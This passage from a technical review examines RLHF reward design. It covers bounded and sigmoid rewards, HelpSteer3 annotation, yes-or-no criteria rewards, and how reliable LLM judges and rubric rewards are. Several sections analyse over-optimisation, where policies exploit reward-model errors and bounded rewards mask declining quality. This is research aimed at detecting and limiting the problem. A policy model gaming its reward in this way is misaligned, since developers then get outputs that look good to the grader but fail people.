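Fu and colleagues use the sigmoid itself, $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, which lies between 0 and 1. They compared several methods by training Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through the data. The reward model had learned from pairs, and another language model judged the results:

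| Reward used in training | Win rate against starting model, corrected for length | MT Bench | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 | 899 |
| Raw | 0.1% | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| Standardised | 0.0% | 1.51 | 3,183 |
| Clipped | 0.0% | 1.26 | 3,096 |
| Rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 4.88 | 1,159 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 | 1,207 |

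The clipping limits were one standard deviation either side of a running average, so the upper limit probably rose with the policy's rewards, which would explain why clipping failed. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling reduced over-optimisation. Developers using a rating scale should therefore clip rewards at the ends of the scale, which stay fixed.

Fu and colleagues suggest that bounded rewards mainly help PPO's critic, the second network that estimates how much reward to expect. Very large rewards make this harder, and bad estimates lead to erratic updates. The log-sigmoid has no lower limit, which may be why it did worse here.

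Part of the improvement may come from a stronger KL penalty. The training used a coefficient of only 0.005, and limiting rewards to between 0 and 1 makes a fixed penalty larger relative to the reward. Raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. But the penalty doesn't explain all of the improvement, because a sigmoid without the reference reward has the same range and did substantially worse.

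The sigmoid did more to prolong good results than to improve the best ones. It helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. Llama 3.1 8B's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with raw rewards, and ended at only about 62% with the sigmoid. Qwen3-4B finished slightly higher with raw rewards (84%) than with the sigmoid (81%).

### When a bound only hides the problem

Bounding limits how much the policy can gain from an error, but the error remains. Suppose a reward model with a linear output gives 4.6 to a strange text and 3.5 to a good answer. With a beta of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the strange text over the good answer by about 60,000. Clipping at 4 reduces this to about 150, but training still favours the strange text. If annotators gave a 4 to a confident falsehood, clipping changes nothing because the score was already within the scale.

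Group standardisation can also undo much of the benefit of passing rewards through a sigmoid. Four responses with centred rewards of 6, 5, 4 and 3 have sigmoid rewards of 0.998, 0.993, 0.982 and 0.953, which are almost equal. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its small standard deviation turns these into advantages of 0.92, 0.68, 0.04 and −1.64. The sigmoid still brings the top responses closer together, but the update is about as strong as it would have been without it.

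A bounded reward can also make training look better than it is. Fu and colleagues recommend stopping when the reward levels off, because their policies still had high win rates at that point. Yang and colleagues' results show why relying on that signal is risky, since a reward near its maximum can't rise much whether the policy is improving or getting worse. Their science policy averaged a training reward of 94.8% late in training, well after the stronger judge's score had peaked near step 200.

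Developers need a separate measure of quality to find that peak, such as new human ratings or a judge not used in training. Stopping the science policy's training at its peak would have avoided a 21.5-point loss, about three times the loss that randomly dropping criteria prevented.

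## Who gives the ratings in current training, people or models?

Both people and models give ratings, but their roles increasingly differ. In the open datasets that Nvidia released in 2025, people mostly compare responses and write comments about them. Scores for single responses often come from a judge, a language model that developers prompt to assess text.

### What people record in HelpSteer3

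Annotators gave 0-to-4 ratings for the first two HelpSteer datasets and added graded comparisons for *HelpSteer2-Preference*. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) followed with graded comparisons of 40,476 pairs of responses, more than four times as many as before. Three to five annotators judged each pair on the same scale from −3 to 3, with no 0, and explained their choice in a sentence or two.

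More than 6,400 people took part. Just over a fifth of the pairs involve code, a fifth are in languages other than English, and an eighth concern science, engineering or mathematics. Annotators needed software work experience to rate the code pairs, fluency to rate those in other languages, and a relevant degree to rate the technical pairs. They could search the internet to check facts, but the guidelines prohibited using language models. Weighted kappa was 0.890 after filtering similar to that used for the earlier datasets.

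Two contractors supplied the annotators. Scale AI's annotators handled all but the multilingual pairs and tended towards 2 or −2, while the judgments from Translated, which handled the rest, peaked near 0. The Nvidia team suggests that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced more similar responses. If training was the cause, a "better" from Scale AI might mean the same as a "slightly better" from Translated. A loss that gives strong preferences more weight would then give Scale AI's pairs more weight even though the underlying preferences were no stronger.

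Ratings haven't disappeared entirely. A companion dataset, HelpSteer3-Feedback, contains written comments on individual responses, and each comment opens by rating the response's helpfulness in words, such as "mostly helpful".

Some developers have replaced human annotators with a model. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and Nectar, two preference datasets from 2023. Wang and colleagues object that GPT-4 was right on only 86.0% of RewardBench pairs, which limits the quality of its labels. They also point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data. Job advertisements don't establish whether those specialists rate responses, compare them or write criteria. Nvidia's datasets are better evidence of the format annotators use, but one company's practice may not be typical.

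### Turning comments into yes-or-no criteria

For *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia researchers converted the HelpSteer3 comments into yes-or-no judgments. They argue that annotators disagree on what separates a 3 from a 4, especially for narrow qualities. People can usually agree on whether an answer is concise, but not on whether it is concise or very concise.

The language model DeepSeek V3 read each comment, listed the criteria it mentioned, such as clarity or accuracy, and recorded whether the response met them. It had to quote the words that supported each verdict. The researchers discarded verdicts of "partially" (13.8% of the total) and kept a criterion only if other annotators' comments on the response contained a similar one. This reduced the number of criteria from 1.2 million to about 100,000. Three volunteers checked 126 of the results, and their majority verdict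 matched the model's 88.9% of the time.

The reward model reads a prompt, a response and one criterion, and predicts "Yes" or "No" as the next word. Its reward is

$$r = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$$

The researchers compared it with a Bradley-Terry model trained on comparisons of the same responses. They used RM-Bench and JudgeBench, a test of whether a model can identify correct answers:

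| Training | Criterion used in the test | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry on comparisons | None | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Yes or no, helpfulness only | Helpfulness | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Yes or no, many criteria | Accuracy throughout | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Yes or no, many criteria | Chosen for each category | 83.6 | 76.3 |

The model in the last row has an unfair advantage because the researchers told it which quality each part of the test measured. With accuracy as the only criterion, its lead over Bradley-Terry shrinks from 5.1 to 3.4 points on RM-Bench and from 7.4 to 2.0 on JudgeBench, which has only a few hundred pairs.

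The helpfulness-only model is the closest thing to a test of ratings. The researchers counted "perfectly" and "mostly" helpful as a yes and "slightly" or "not" helpful as a no, and used only responses for which all three annotators' ratings came out as the same answer. Even this two-point rating did at least as well as the comparisons.

A yes-or-no judgment can still produce an unbounded reward. If the reward is the log-odds of "Yes", it rises from 2.2 to 6.9 as the probability of "Yes" rises from 90% to 99.9%, so a policy can keep gaining by making the reward model more certain. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which scores whether a piece of reasoning is correct, uses the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", which always lies between 0 and 1.

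Training with the yes-or-no criteria also produced a better policy. Qwen3-32B's score on the second version of Arena Hard rose from 44.0% to 55.6%, compared with 47.5% when the Bradley-Terry model supplied the rewards. But this experiment used a different yes-or-no model, which reasoned at length before answering, so the larger gain may not be due to the criteria.

### Asking a model for a score

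Developers can also get scores without training a reward model. They give a judge model the user's question and the response, describe the scale, and ask for a number from 1 to 10. Some prompts include anchors or ask for a short explanation before the number. A program reads the number from the reply and often rescales it to between 0 and 1.

The judge's printed number leaves out the probabilities it gives to the other possible scores. Developers can get a finer value, the expected score, by averaging all the possible scores weighted by the judge's probabilities, as with the reward model that outputs a probability for every score from 1 to 9.

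Suppose the judge gives one response a 50% chance of a 7, 40% of an 8 and 10% of a 9. It gives another response a 30% chance of a 6, 50% of a 7 and 20% of an 8. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the expected scores are 7.6 and 6.9. According to *TrustJudge* (2025), using only the most likely score is a main reason judges' scores contradict their comparisons.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared taking a model's most likely score on a scale from 1 to 9 with taking its expected score, the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. Using the expected score raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0%, and that of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B from 72.2% to 79.3%. Across several models and types of judgment, the expected score beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases.

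Breaking ties accounts for most of GPT-4o's gain. Its most likely scores were equal for 17% of pairs, and in those pairs the expected score was higher for the right response 72% of the time. Because a tie counts as half right, breaking ties adds almost four percentage points to accuracy. A longer scale did not reduce ties. With 99 points instead of nine, GPT-4o's most likely scores were equal for 20% of pairs.

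Asking a model judge for an explanation before the score often made the scores worse, because the judge then put nearly all the probability on one number. For GPT-4o, the typical spread fell from about 10% of the scale's length to 4%. These judges wrote only brief explanations, so the result may not apply to newer models trained to reason at length.

### How closely do model scores match people's?

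*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* compared the average score from 12 graduate students with the average from six language models. The table shows their agreement as an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if the two averages match exactly and falls if they differ in level or in order:

| Task | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
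| Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Open-ended questions (MT Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All tasks together | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

The range from 0 to 5 didn't produce the highest agreement on every task, and with only 25 items per task, the differences between ranges could easily be due to chance. Agreement depended far more on the task than on the range. It was weakest on summaries, truthfulness and open-ended questions, the tasks most like a chatbot's work.

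A single model's ratings also match the students' less closely than the average of six models does. On the 0-to-5 scale, individual models' agreement with the students over all tasks ranged from 0.816 for GPT-4o to 0.596 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

Two model judges can agree equally well with people about which texts are better and still give very different scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 977 Brazilian school essays from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most lenient model scored the essays 219 points higher on average than the harshest. The human scores came from essay-correction websites that published one set of scores per essay, so errors in those scores may have lowered the correlations. The preregistered study has one author and is so far available as a preprint.

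A judge that scores every response low by the same amount doesn't affect reinforcement learning, because subtracting the baseline removes the offset. Strictness matters when developers use a fixed cut-off, such as discarding every response below a 7, or switch judges partway through training. In Sunkavalli's study, moving to a newer version of the same judge changed scores by up to 133 points.

Small models can be too inaccurate to use as judges. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, asked 13 models with at most 8 billion parameters to score four responses to each prompt from 1 to 10. The models gave the best response the highest score only 17.3% of the time, while random guessing would pick it 25% of the time. Ties and unusable replies may explain why the result was below chance. Within the Qwen3 family, accuracy rose from 16.2% for the smallest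 model to 32.2% for the largest.

### How often does a judge repeat its own score?

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same judge can score the same response differently each time. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three judges three times each with identical prompts. When the judges assessed whether a summary was faithful to its source, Krippendorff's alpha between runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. They were less consistent when choosing between two chatbots' conversations, where even Qwen3 gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

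When rating summaries from 1 to 5, two of the three judges repeated their scores fairly reliably for coherence and factual consistency, but all three were unreliable on fluency. If nearly all the summaries were fluent, alpha could be low even if scores differed little between runs, as it was for people's coherence scores in HelpSteer2.

Other studies found better consistency. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), alpha between runs was above 0.70 on nearly every criterion for judging how software agents carry out tasks. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro score plans for a space-mission problem five times. A single score had a reliability of 0.748, and the average of five had a reliability of 0.937.

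An LLM judge's repeatability across varied texts can overstate its usefulness for training, because reinforcement learning depends on differences between responses to the same prompt. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored eight transcription attempts for each of 39 tables, then repeated the scoring twice. All three scores were identical for 68.6% of the attempts, but the same attempt or attempts ranked top every time for only 41% of the tables.

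Developers can make a model judge give the same answer each time by always taking its most likely answer, but that answer can still be wrong. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's test of judging whether summaries are faithful, Qwen3's accuracy was 79.2% with this setting and averaged 79.4% across single runs with random sampling. A majority vote over three random runs reached 80.6%. Sunkavalli likewise found that averaging repeated essay scores made them more stable but not more accurate.

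### One score or a checklist?

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared single scores with the kind of prompt-specific checklists that Yang and colleagues used as rewards. In the simplest version, the reward is again the weighted share of criteria that the response meets, with weights of 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

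One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. Its checklist has two essential criteria (one is a safe dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, and the weights add up to 5.3. A response that fails only the safe-dose criterion still scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. The checklist shows why the response lost points, but meeting the other criteria can still make up for a dangerous mistake.

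In another version, the judge sees the whole checklist and gives one score from 1 to 10. This worked best overall, and the researchers used it in their most detailed comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 3,500 medical prompts, with 16 responses per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They then tested it on 1,000 other prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark that scores answers against criteria written by physicians:

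| What the judge saw besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A checklist that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A checklist that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A checklist that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The experiment shows that a judge gives more useful ratings when it has a checklist of what a good answer to the particular prompt should contain. The checklist acts as a set of anchors for that prompt. A fixed list of general criteria, applied to every prompt as the HelpSteer attributes are, did worse than checklists written for each prompt. The experiment doesn't show that ratings are worse than checklists, because all five policies learned from scores between 1 and 10.

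Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest checklist was significantly better than a reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points. HealthBench also favours training with checklists, because it uses checklists to score the answers. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with no checklist, training with checklists improved accuracy by up to 7% relative to training with plain scores, compared with a gain of up to 31% on HealthBench.

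Checklists helped weak judges most. The policy trained with the smallest judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, was the worst when judges gave plain scores, but with checklists it nearly matched the policies trained with larger judges.

Later work has tried to make the verdicts more dependable. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading models propose criteria, which are then merged into one list. Code checks the criteria that have an exact answer, such as a time or a multiple-choice letter, and a language model judges only the rest. This leaves the policy fewer grading errors to exploit, but the language model still has to judge qualities that code can't check, such as whether an explanation is clear.

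### What people are still needed for

Human scores can correct a judge's strictness. In Sunkavalli's study, 30 to 100 essays with human scores were enough to remove most of the error that calibration could remove. In the worst case, the share of essays that a judge wrongly failed fell from 56% to 10%. Calibration did not fix disagreements about which essays were better. Rescoring the same 20 essays after each update detected four of the five changes in strictness between versions.

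People also supply the knowledge behind the criteria. When the model had a reference answer, Gunjal and colleagues' model-written checklists were 3.9 points better and about as good as checklists written by people. Experts may therefore not need to write every criterion, but the model needs a reliable source for what a correct answer contains. The yes-or-no criteria in *RLBFF* came from comments that thousands of people wrote.

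Human labels can also reveal faults that automatic tests miss. *RLBFF* introduces PrincipleBench, a benchmark built from 487 pairs on which three annotators agreed about qualities such as clarity, repetition and missing information. The paper's reasoning reward model had the best score on JudgeBench, 81.4%, compared with 76.3% for its faster yes-or-no model. On PrincipleBench the faster model did better, scoring 91.6% to the reasoning model's 83.8%. *RLBFF* suggests that models trained to reason about mathematics and code may give too much weight to correctness and too little to the other qualities people want in an answer.
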